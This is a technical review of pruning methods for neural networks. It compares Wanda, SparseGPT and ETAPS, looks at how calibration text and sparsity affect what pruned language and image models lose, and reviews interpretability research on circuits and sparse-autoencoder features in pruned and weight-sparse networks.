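Importance in the second step is the square of the entry times an estimate of its curvature, as in Optimal Brain Damage.

*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, from October 2026, describes a method called ETAPS that needs less computation. For high sparsities, it prunes in 32 steps, removing fewer weights as it goes, following Zhu and Gupta's schedule. Between steps, it trains only about 1% of the weights of LLaMA-2-7B. It ranks weights across the whole model by their size times the average absolute value of their gradient. The table compares perplexity for LLaMA-2-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.47 and an average accuracy of 60.2% before pruning.

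| Sparsity | Wanda | SparseGPT | ELSA | ETAPS | Accuracy with ETAPS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 77.1 | 27.8 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 49.2 |
| 80% | 2,226 | 119 | 18.0 | 14.2 | 44.5 |
| 90% | 6,477 | 1,369 | 28.0 | 21.0 | 38.8 |

Most of this improvement comes from training. At 90% sparsity, retraining all the weights that Wanda kept lowered perplexity from 6,477 to 31.3, close to ELSA's 28.0. Lee and colleagues had reported a wider gap, 42.4 for retraining after Wanda and 27.0 for ELSA, so ELSA's advantage depends partly on how well researchers retrain the Wanda-pruned model. Without any training between cuts, ETAPS reached only 463. But the learned masks at 60% sparsity show that optimising the whole model's loss can help even when the weights stay frozen, so Lee and colleagues' criticism of layer-wise pruning seems partly right.

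Gradual cuts help mainly at high sparsity. In the ETAPS experiments, a single cut with the same amount of training gave slightly better perplexity than gradual cuts at 50% sparsity (6.54 compared with 6.66) but much worse perplexity at 90% (34.2 compared with 21.0). Four cuts brought the perplexity at 90% down to 22.0. Cutting more at the start also helped. Raising the sparsity at a constant rate gave 29.6, because it left larger cuts for the end. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) found the same advantage for early cuts when pruning OPT-125M with another gradual method.

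Even the best 90% sparse model had lost most of its measured ability. Its accuracy was only about 6 points above that of the model ruined by pruning with Wanda, and 21 points below the original's. These methods allow more weights to be removed while the model still predicts text reasonably well. Since they also change the remaining weights, their results aren't evidence that the original model contained a working subnetwork with a tenth of its weights.

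### The calibration text

Wanda needs very little calibration data. Sun and colleagues report a perplexity of 7.26 for LLaMA-7B pruned with 128 text samples. For a single sample, they report 7.66 in one place and 7.46 in another, while SparseGPT reached 10.22. Wanda estimates only one size for each input, but SparseGPT estimates how every pair of inputs varies together and then inverts the resulting matrix. One sample contains 2,048 tokens, too few to make that matrix invertible for a layer with 4,096 inputs without the added constant.

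But those tests varied the amount of text, not the kind. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B to 60% sparsity with different kinds of calibration text. They measured what percentage of its original score the model kept on general language, common sense, code and mathematics, then averaged the four.

| Calibration text | Overall, Wanda | Overall, SparseGPT | Code, Wanda | Code, SparseGPT |
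|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (C4) | 34.0 | 40.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Mathematics problems (MetaMath) | 34.9 | 50.0 | 6.7 | 19.9 |
| Equal mix of four kinds | 37.8 | 58.8 | 14.7 | 52.3 |

In Xu and colleagues' main comparison, the overall figure varied across calibration sets by 4.4 points for Wanda and 18.8 for SparseGPT. They suggest that SparseGPT is more sensitive because it uses the calibration text both to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the rest, though the comparison doesn't prove this. SparseGPT also did better than Wanda with every calibration set, so the near tie on WikiText at 50% sparsity doesn't extend to other abilities at 60%.

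Wanda's overall figure was steadier. It varied by less than one point whether Wanda used web text, Wikipedia or either of two sets of mathematics problems, but the figures for general language and code still varied by about seven points each.

The choice of calibration text matters more as sparsity rises. With SparseGPT, the advantage of the mixed text over C4 grew from 4.6 points at 30% sparsity to 18.8 at 60%. At low sparsity, a mask chosen from web text can apparently still keep most of the weights that are important for code and mathematics. At 60%, fewer weights remain, and a method calibrated without code is less likely to keep those that matter mainly for code.

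## What pruned language models can no longer do

Calibration results show that a pruned model's overall score can stay steady while its score on one ability, such as writing code, changes considerably. Other averages also hide losses, which researchers began to look for in image classifiers in 2019.

### Damage to particular images and classes

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet at each of several sparsities, using Zhu and Gupta's gradual magnitude pruning. They looked for classes whose accuracy changed more or less than overall accuracy. They also counted the images whose most common predicted label differed between the pruned and unpruned copies.

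| Compression | Accuracy (%) | Classes with an unusual change | Images with a new usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights rounded to 16 bits | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |

Some of these differences are due to chance. With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance threshold, about 50 classes would pass the test if pruning affected every class equally. Rounding the weights to 16 bits hardly changes a network, yet it produced 58 such classes and 2,019 relabelled images. The effect of 30% sparsity is therefore hard to tell from noise. At 90% sparsity, though, overall accuracy fell by four points, but the changes were uneven across most classes, and the classes that got worse fell much further than the others rose.

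Pruning mostly changed the answers for images that were already hard to label. The unpruned networks labelled only 39.8% of the affected images correctly, compared with 76.8% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to describe a sample of affected and unaffected images. Of the affected images, 59% showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9%. About 20% had a wrong or inadequate official label, compared with 9%.

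Training these networks during pruning did not prevent the uneven damage. At 90% sparsity, pruning changed the label assigned to 2.2% of images on CIFAR-10, an easier task with only ten classes, compared with 10.3% on ImageNet.

### Fact recall fails before reading does

*Compressing LLMs* (Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues, 2023) tested how far each method could prune Vicuna, a chatbot made from LLaMA, before the model lost more than 5% of its original score. On short factual questions, the model had lost more than that by 30–35% sparsity with SparseGPT, Wanda and magnitude pruning, although perplexity changed little up to 45–60%.

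The models did better when the prompt contained documents with the answers. Vicuna-7B then stayed within the limit up to about 40% sparsity and Vicuna-13B up to about 50%. Pruned models also summarised news articles well, though less so when the articles were long. In open-ended conversation, where a model must supply its own knowledge, pruned models stayed within the limit up to about 25% sparsity and wrote more repetitive text. No model with 2:4 sparsity stayed within the limit on any of these tasks.

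Jaiswal and colleagues also compared Vicuna-13B, pruned to the size of Vicuna-7B, with the unpruned Vicuna-7B. The pruned model scored 46.3% on MMLU with SparseGPT and 45.3% with Wanda, no better than the smaller model's 46.7%. Sun and colleagues had found that the pruned larger model did clearly better with LLaMA, so whether a pruned large model beats an unpruned small one seems to depend on the model.

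In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) distinguished more carefully between recalling a fact and using the prompt. They used SparseGPT to prune two OPT and two LLaMA models, each with 13 to 33 billion weights. The table gives the highest sparsity at which the models' average accuracy stayed within 5% of its original value.

| Task | Source of the answer | Highest sparsity |
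|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, question only | Training | 30% |
| WebQuestions, question only | Training | 40% |
| TriviaQA, with a document | Prompt or training | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions, with a document | Prompt or training | 60% |
| DisentQA, with a document that gives a made-up answer | Prompt | 70% |
| Labelling numbers by a linear rule or a small neural network | Examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Labelling numbers by a decision tree | Examples in the prompt | 70% |

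In the labelling tasks, the prompt contained 32 examples, each with four whole numbers and a label determined by a hidden rule. The model then had to label a new set of numbers. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the pattern from its prompt while its weights stay the same.

Jin and colleagues made the linear rule harder by adding more numbers to each example, until the models could barely learn it. Heavy pruning still did little further harm, so easy labelling tasks alone don't explain why pruning had so little effect. OPT-30B even improved by 9.7% on the questions with made-up answers. Pruning may have weakened its memory of the true answers, which would otherwise interfere with using the document's answers.

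Unpruned models of different sizes show the same pattern. OPT-13B was more than 5% less accurate than OPT-30B on questions asked without documents, but even the 6.7-billion-weight model stayed within 5% of OPT-30B when documents were provided. Jin and colleagues suggested that the number of weights needed to store facts grows with the number of facts, while one small general mechanism may support many kinds of in-context learning.

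They also pruned two parts of LLaMA-13B separately: its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and its feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. Removing 60% of the feed-forward weights lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. The feed-forward pruning also removed about twice as many weights, because those layers are larger. But the two cuts harmed in-context learning by similar amounts, which suggests that fact recall depends more on the feed-forward layers.

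Newer models show a related difference between common and rare knowledge. In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) used SparseGPT to remove half the weights of six models, including versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 with up to 70 billion weights. The models generally kept more of their score on broad academic subjects than on questions about particular real and fictional characters. The gap was wider after pruning than after quantisation.

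### Small weights and difficult tasks

In *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023), Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues argued that small weights hold knowledge that difficult tasks need, and that deleting them does irreversible damage. The title refers to DNA that biologists once thought useless. The main experiments used magnitude pruning and varied task difficulty, for example by giving fewer worked examples, a longer document or less training data.

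Vicuna-7B could lose 14% of its weights with no drop in MMLU accuracy when the prompt included five worked examples, but the same pruning lowered accuracy when the prompt included none. Accuracy also fell faster on the tests where the unpruned model trailed people the most. SparseGPT and Wanda produced the same pattern, and their advantage over magnitude pruning was larger on easy tasks than on hard ones.

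Some of these measures of difficulty partly produce the result themselves. Yin and colleagues treated a question with four options as harder than one with two, and measured the drop as a share of the original score. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers before pruning and 20% afterwards, and guesses the rest. With two options its score falls from 70% to 60%, a relative drop of 14%. With four options it falls from 55% to 40%, a relative drop of 27%. The relative drop is nearly twice as large on the "harder" test, even though the model lost the same amount of knowledge.

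To test whether the damage was permanent, Yin and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on specific tasks. They could freeze the smallest weights at their original values without harming performance, up to 90% of all weights on easier tasks and 70% on harder ones. But the model did worse when they set the small weights to zero before training them. The original values of these weights therefore mattered, not just the number of weights free to learn.

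However, this training used only examples of the task itself. Longer retraining helped LLaMA-7B more in Sun and colleagues' experiments, recovering about two thirds of the accuracy the model lost when Wanda pruned it to 50% sparsity. So "irreversible" is too strong a word for pruning damage in general, although ordinary zero-shot tests may not cover the abilities that are hardest to restore.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

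Most benchmark averages reported for pruned models come from multiple-choice tests. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares these with tests in which the model must write its answer. The table gives the results, in per cent, for Mistral-7B-Instruct with whole layers removed.

| Test | Unpruned | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 feed-forward layers |
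|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| Average of five multiple-choice tests | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K, written mathematics | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open, short factual answers | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| Average of five written tests | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |

A related document-search model also kept most of its performance, with its average score falling from 58.9 to 53.4 and 56.8, respectively, after the same two cuts.

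Removing single weights is much less drastic than removing layers, but it had the same uneven effect when He and colleagues pruned half the weights of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Wanda or SparseGPT. Scores on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, changed only a little, while GSM8K scores fell sharply, especially with 2:4 sparsity.

Their explanation starts with how a model chooses a token. The last layer produces a list of numbers, $h$, called the hidden state. A matrix turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, $z=Wh$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

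$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. When He and colleagues pruned one layer at a time, the hidden state and the scores usually kept almost the same direction, except at the first and last layers, but the probabilities often changed considerably.

This can happen because the probabilities depend on differences between scores. If pruning changes the scores by $\Delta z$ and the probabilities from $p$ to $q$, then

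$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z)}{2T^2}$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Likely tokens count more in the variance on the right. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but raising one likely token's score and lowering another's can change which token ranks first when the two are close.

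Suppose only two tokens are likely, with scores of 20 and 19.5. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 62% and 38%. If pruning changes the scores to 19.6 and 19.9, each score moves by only about 2%, but the probabilities become 43% and 57%. The formula gives a divergence of 0.075, close to the exact value of 0.078.

A multiple-choice test compares the probabilities of a few options once. When a model writes, each token it picks becomes part of the input for the next, so one changed token affects everything after it. The model also reuses stored results from earlier tokens, and any errors in them carry forward. If an answer needs 100 correct tokens and each has a 99% chance of being right, the whole answer is right only 37% of the time.

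The accumulation account has gaps. He et al. measured how far the pruned model's output moved from the original's, but two correct solutions can use different words. Accumulation also explains the NQ-Open result less well, since those answers are only a few words long. Removing feed-forward layers did far more harm on NQ-Open than removing attention layers, which fits Jin et al.'s finding about fact recall. But heavily pruned models produced long runs of gibberish, so the low score may reflect a general breakdown.

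### Reasoning models that don't stop

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering, so errors have more time to build up. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned several of these models with SparseGPT, using the models' own reasoning as calibration text. The table covers two models that DeepSeek made from Qwen, tested on hard math problems that each had solved before pruning. Each model could write up to 16,384 tokens.

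| Model and sparsity | Still correct (%) | Did not finish (%) | Finished with a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, 50% | 91.7 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 7 billion weights, 60% | 77.8 | 16.8 | 5.4 |
| 14 billion weights, 50% | 89.2 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 14 billion weights, 60% | 74.3 | 16.4 | 9.3 |

As sparsity rose from 50% to 60%, nearly all the extra failures were answers that never finished. At 60% sparsity, about 40% of the unfinished attempts on this benchmark had already stated the correct answer, typically in the first 13% of the text.

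At 60% sparsity, a pruned model could still identify where to stop reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues gave pruned models the unpruned model's solutions and measured the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning. At the point where the unpruned model had stopped, the 7-billion-weight model gave this marker a probability of 92% at 60% sparsity, but only 4% at 70%. When the pruned models generated their own solutions, they tended to repeat themselves. If a paragraph repeated an earlier one, the chance that the next paragraph would also repeat one was 3% before pruning and 33% at 60% sparsity.

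Failure to stop explains only part of the damage. About 60% of the unfinished attempts never stated the correct answer. On AIME-25, a set of 30 competition problems, raising the limit to 65,536 tokens cut the share of attempts the smaller model left unfinished at 50% sparsity from 42.5% to 12.5%. Accuracy hardly changed, so most of the attempts that now finished must have been wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to correct the problem directly. They calculated the average difference between hidden states in attempts that finished and attempts that looped, then added this difference to the hidden state while the model wrote. At 60% sparsity, this raised the larger model's average accuracy on three benchmarks from 44.0% to 47.1%, compared with 71.9% before pruning.

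### Deleted content or a general error

Pruning may delete particular stored content, such as individual facts, and leave other abilities intact. It may instead add a small error to everything the model computes, which would reverse close decisions first and harm long answers most. Hooker and colleagues' results on ambiguous photographs fit a general error. Jin and colleagues' results look more like deletion, because in-context learning survived pruning that damaged fact recall.

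But the order in which abilities fail is not conclusive. For a rare fact, a model may give the right answer only slightly more probability than a wrong one, so a general error would remove that fact early too. Testing whether a lost ability comes back without the model relearning it is more informative.

Repeated attempts can help distinguish a lost ability from a less reliable one, because a model that had lost the ability completely would keep failing. Ning and colleagues let pruned models try each problem in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, up to 100 times. Pruning reduced success on the first attempt, but repeated attempts recovered part of the loss. However, counting a problem as solved after any successful attempt can hide a large decline. If the chance of writing a correct program falls from 50% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is still 99.4%.

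Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, tested whether compression erases knowledge or only makes it harder to reach. They tried to repair compressed models in two ways. One was to train a short series of extra inputs that go before each question, which can redirect a model but have little room for new facts. The other was LoRA, which trains small matrices that are added to the model's weights. The extra inputs worked about as well overall as LoRA, so Hoang and colleagues concluded that the knowledge was still in the compressed models.

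Their results for pruned models are weaker than that conclusion suggests. With LLaMA-7B pruned to 50% sparsity by SparseGPT, the average score on nine tests rose only from 57.2% to 57.5% with the extra inputs and 57.6% with LoRA. TriviaQA accuracy rose more, from 28.9% to 30.9% with the best extra inputs and 33.3% with LoRA. Training used about 41 million tokens of web text or Wikipedia articles, probably too little to contain most of the missing answers. LoRA's larger gain therefore also suggests that some facts survived pruning, but that the model's weights had to change before it could use them.

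Nguyen and colleagues provide stronger evidence with a version of LoRA that left the deleted weights at zero. Training each pruned model took about six hours on one GPU. At 60% sparsity, the training raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 14.7% to 33.4% for the 7-billion-weight model and from 37.6% to 51.8% for the larger one. The training text was solved mathematics problems, so it can't have taught the models much programming. Some of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer.

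The solutions came from the unpruned 14-billion-weight model, so the smaller model also learned from a stronger one. The larger model learned only from its own output from before pruning and recovered about 40% of what it had lost.

Better calibration can also prevent a lot of damage without retraining. With Xu and colleagues' mixed text, a pruned model kept about half of its coding score instead of almost none. This result fits both explanations, because the calibration text could determine either which content pruning deletes or which outputs receive the largest errors.

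The benefit of calibrating on a model's own reasoning is less clear for reasoning models. DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight model scored 24.2% on AIME-25 and 32.6% on LiveCodeBench after SparseGPT pruned it to 50% sparsity with its own reasoning as calibration text. With Wanda and web text, it scored 19.2% and 31.8%. These differences are within the variation between runs, and the two setups differ in pruning method as well as text.

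So at moderate sparsity, a general error seems to cause much of the measured loss. That error probably doesn't cause all of the loss, especially in heavily pruned models. Jin and colleagues' smaller unpruned models also recalled fewer facts, even though their weights were trained together from the start. A model with few enough weights will probably lack room for some facts, however well researchers repair it.

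## Features and circuits inside pruned networks

Benchmarks measure how well a pruned network performs, but they don't show whether it carries out the original computation with fewer connections or computes something different. With most of the weights gone, the computation might also be easier to follow, as Hassibi and Stork hoped in 1992. Recent studies have investigated both questions by examining the internals of much larger networks.

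### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes a model's internal values as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, give the usual form:

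$$h=\sigma(W_Ex+b_E),\qquad \hat x=W_Dh+b_D$$

Here $x$ is the list of values at one point in the model, $h$ is a much longer list that is mostly zeros, and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction of $x$ from $h$. Training reduces the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty on the size of $h$. Each entry of $h$ represents a feature, such as "this word starts with S", and $W_D$ is a dictionary that gives each feature its own direction.

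A circuit is a small set of a network's parts that is enough to reproduce one behaviour. To find one, researchers attach a switch to every part and train the switches to preserve the behaviour with as few parts on as possible. A part that is switched off usually outputs its average value, whatever the input. This is also a form of pruning, but it is only used to measure the network and doesn't change its weights.

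### More modular weights, but no smaller circuits

Earlier studies had found that pruning made the individual neurons of image classifiers no easier to interpret. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) also studied circuits. Zhang pruned the main network, a Transformer called DeiT-III trained on ImageNet, with Wanda and retrained it for two passes through the training images. Accuracy was 83.7% before pruning, 80.4% at 70% sparsity and 61.5% at 90%.

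Retraining changes a network even without pruning, so Zhang also gave an unpruned copy the same two passes of retraining. A score for how well single neurons separate one class from the others was 0.853 in the original network, 0.773 in the retrained unpruned copy, and 0.791 in the 70% sparse network. Retraining had therefore caused the drop, and pruning had reversed a little of it. In a second network, DeiT-B, pruning lowered the score instead, so its effect on single neurons may vary between networks.

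Zhang next measured how modular the weights were. An algorithm divided the neurons of each feed-forward block into groups with strong connections within them and weak ones between them. Sparse networks are easier to divide, so Zhang measured the modularity gap, which is how much more cleanly the real weights divide than shuffled copies of them. The gap doubled to 0.54 at 70% sparsity, while retraining alone left it unchanged. Most of the increase came from which weights Wanda had removed, since the gap was only 0.33 when the shuffled copies kept their zeros in the same places.

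Zhang chose 100 classes and looked for a circuit for each one, meaning a small set of nodes that reproduced the network's decisions about that class, including its mistakes. The nodes were neurons, channels and the inputs to attention heads, 74,160 in all. Zhang compared circuits that matched their networks equally well.

| Measure | Original | 70% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
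| Average circuit, share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Average circuit, share of nonzero weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Nodes common to nearly all circuits, relative to circuit size | 0.177 | 0.184 | 0.197 |

Pruning removed weights from the circuits but did not shrink them, and they overlapped as much as before. The circuits contained about three times fewer weights at 70% sparsity and nine times fewer at 90%. The whole network had lost slightly more, with 3.3 and 10 times fewer weights, so pruning had not simplified the circuits more than the network as a whole.

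The slight growth in circuit size is less certain. In a separate comparison, retraining alone added 0.24 percentage points to circuit size, and pruning added another 0.58. Pruned networks are also more fragile. With a random 10% of nodes switched off, the original network kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% sparse network about half, and the 90% sparse network almost none. A fragile network may need more nodes left on, even if its computation is no more complex. Zhang therefore also set the switched-off nodes to their values from other images instead of their average values. The 70% sparse network still had larger circuits than the original, but the 90% sparse network no longer clearly did.

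### Restoring the weights in one class's circuit

A circuit's size means little if the circuit doesn't contain what the class depends on. To test whether it does, Zhang pruned DeiT-III to 70% sparsity without retraining and then, for each class, restored deleted weights that had connected two nodes of that class's circuit in the original network. The weights restored for each class were a few per cent of the weights in the network's blocks.

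Accuracy fell most on the American alligator class, from 92% to 48% after pruning with Wanda, and restoring the weights in that class's circuit brought it back to 92%. Across the 100 classes, restoring each class's circuit undid 93% of the drop in the log-probability of the correct class after Wanda, and 81% after magnitude pruning. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, or between random nodes, undid at most 42%.

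The damage to each class therefore comes mostly through a small set of connections, much of which is specific to that class. Pruning could still be either deleting particular content or adding a general error, because both could act through those connections. But this finding helps explain why Hooker and colleagues found such uneven damage. At 90% sparsity, classes with larger circuits in the original network tended to lose more accuracy, with rank correlations of about 0.4.

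### Language models trained with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, obtained much smaller circuits by making language models sparse during training. The models learned to predict Python code, and the sparsest had about one nonzero weight in 1,000. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with a dense model and typically reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. Zeroed weights still received gradients, so they could become nonzero again.

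Gao and colleagues extracted circuits for 20 simple two-choice tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges (nonzero weights between nodes) as those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first feed-forward layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another neuron's activation is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

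Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than its small size alone.

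Counting edges favours sparse models, because any set of nodes has fewer connections in a sparse network. Some of the 16-fold difference could therefore arise in the same way as the lower weight counts in Zhang's circuits. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on short stories and counted nodes instead. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Training with few weights therefore seems to reduce the number of nodes in a circuit, whereas pruning DeiT-III did not.

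Drori also showed that this method can find circuits the model doesn't use. In one test, Drori looked for a circuit for a nonsensical task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". As with supermasks, choosing which parts to keep can create a function that the original network did not compute.

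In another test, the correct pronoun depended on the first of two names. The two names always had opposite genders in the examples used to extract circuits, so a circuit could also succeed by using the second name and outputting the pronoun of the opposite gender. Many circuits did this and got nearly every answer wrong when both names had the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on those sentences, so it must have worked differently from these circuits.

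One cause is normalisation, which scales up the weaker signals left when most nodes are switched off. Zhang limited this effect, because without the limit the pruned networks' circuits can look smaller than the original's. Drori set the switched-off nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages, which Drori thinks may give more faithful circuits. The ratio of 16 is therefore uncertain, but these problems affect how circuits are extracted and don't show that sparse training fails to simplify a model.

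Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights without extracting circuits. They used a language model to write a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". They then kept the weight only where the rule applied and, in a second test, only where it did not. For a rule to pass, the first test had to preserve at least 75% of the weight's effect on prediction, and the second at most 25%. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed reliably on new text.

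| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

Most weights failed even in the sparse models. The gap between sparse and dense models is partly because single weights in dense models rarely have a large effect, so there is little for a rule to describe.

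### Why the timing of sparsity can matter

During sparse training, each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels. Spreading one concept over many channels uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere, so training favours compact arrangements. Pruning begins after training has already organised a dense network's computation, and Zhang suggests that this is why the circuits did not shrink. Retraining DeiT-III for two passes with small steps also left little room for its computation to change.

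The sparsity levels also differ greatly. At 90% sparsity, a neuron in DeiT-III's feed-forward layers keeps about 77 of its 768 inputs, while a neuron in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models has only a few connections.

Another obstacle is that dense networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, by letting the features overlap. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread explains that this overlap can create interference weights, which are useless or harmful connections between features. Removing them could leave a sparse network that shows the real computation. But each of these connections depends on many of the network's actual weights, which also serve other features, so it may be impossible to remove the interference by deleting individual weights without damaging something useful. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight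 sparsity*, sparse training is a straightforward way to avoid interference weights altogether.

If this explanation is right, it should be possible to simplify a dense network after training by giving it new units. Zhang cites Yan and colleagues, who did this by rewriting a language model's weights as products of sparse matrices and found smaller circuits. The cleanest test would be to train DeiT-III's architecture with sparse weights from the start, which Zhang leaves to future work.

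Sparse training isn't a practical substitute for pruning, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse training will probably never produce models as capable as the best dense ones.

### A simpler response to the image

Pruning might simplify how a network responds to its inputs even if it leaves the circuits as large as before. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two classifiers of small photographs, ResNet-56 and VGG-19. It described a network's score for an image as a sum of about 50 to 150 interactions. Some interactions contribute only when every patch in a group is visible, and others when at least one is.

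Light pruning mainly removed interactions involving four or more patches and barely changed accuracy. About half of these interactions had raised the score for the correct class and half had lowered it, so their effects largely cancelled. Accuracy fell sharply once pruning began to remove interactions involving one to three patches.

This may explain why networks tolerate some pruning, but it is weaker evidence that they become simpler. Pruning also creates new interactions. An interaction counts as removed even if its effect only changes sign, so a small general error could make many weak interactions count as removed. The main experiments also used structured pruning, so their results may not apply to pruning individual weights.

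### Do the same features survive?

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on three small language models before and after pruning. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature found in the pruned model had closely matching directions and were each other's nearest match. Rarely active features survived most often. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights of Google's Gemma 3 1B, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth. They concluded that pruning preserves specialised features and destroys generic ones.

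There are good reasons to doubt this. One is the state of the pruned Gemma model, which had these perplexities:

| Sparsity | Magnitude pruning | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| 20% | 93.8 | 286 |
| 30% | 333 | 822 |
| 40% | 4,472 | 9,315 |
| 50% | over 1,000,000 | 34,020 |

Wanda did worse than magnitude pruning from 20% to 40% sparsity in Borobia and colleagues' figures, although they write that it consistently did better. At 50% sparsity, Wanda had raised LLaMA-7B's perplexity by less than a third, so a rise to 34,020 suggests a fault in the pruning or the measurement. The results for Llama 3.2 1B are more believable. Wanda raised its perplexity from 17.7 to 20.9 at 30% sparsity, and rare features survived better in this model too, at 95.7% compared with 56.5% for common ones.

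A second problem could affect all three models. Borobia and colleagues trained several dictionaries for each model from different random seeds, which set the random choices in training. Only about 1–4% of features matched between two dictionaries for the same model with different seeds, but 50–80% matched between dictionaries for the dense and pruned models at low sparsity. The researchers treat this gap as proof that the matches reflect real effects of pruning.

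However, the paper also says that seed 0 was the reference for comparisons between models. If the dense and pruned dictionaries both started from seed 0, they probably began with the same random directions. A feature that moved little during training would match its counterpart in the other dictionary, regardless of how pruning had changed the model.

If the dense and pruned dictionaries started from the same directions, that could also explain why rare features seem to survive. A rarely active feature gets few updates, so it tends to stay near its starting direction. With Wanda at 50% sparsity, 65.2% of Gemma's rarest features survived but only 0.6% of its most common ones. The pruned model could barely predict text, so it seems unlikely that most of its specialised features still worked. The paper doesn't say whether the starting directions were the same, but comparing dense and pruned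 dictionaries trained from different seeds would test this explanation.

Borobia and colleagues also found that removing a feature that survived pruning changed the model's output about as much as removing one that was lost. They removed one feature at a time, rebuilt the model's internal values from the remaining features, and measured how much the output changed. In the unpruned Gemma 3, the average change was 0.695 for the features that survived best and 0.696 for those that survived worst. The averages are probably so close because most of the change came from errors in the rebuilding. Only 64 of the dictionary's 9,216 features are active at a time, so removing one usually adds no further change.

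### Using the original model's dictionary

Applying one fixed dictionary to a model before and after pruning avoids the matching problem. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili did this with GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, using Wanda to remove half of each model's weights. The original dictionary worked nearly as well on the pruned models as a new one trained on them. In one test on an attention layer, the original preserved the model's predictions slightly better, scoring 0.852 compared with 0.824.

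Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, compared pruning methods in the same way. They proved that the extra error in a fixed dictionary's reconstruction has a limit that depends on

$$\varepsilon^2=\operatorname{tr}(\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^{\top})$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change in a layer's weights and $\Sigma$ contains the average products of its inputs. This is the average squared change in the layer's outputs, which SparseGPT tries to keep small. Wanda uses only the diagonal of $\Sigma$, and magnitude pruning ignores it.

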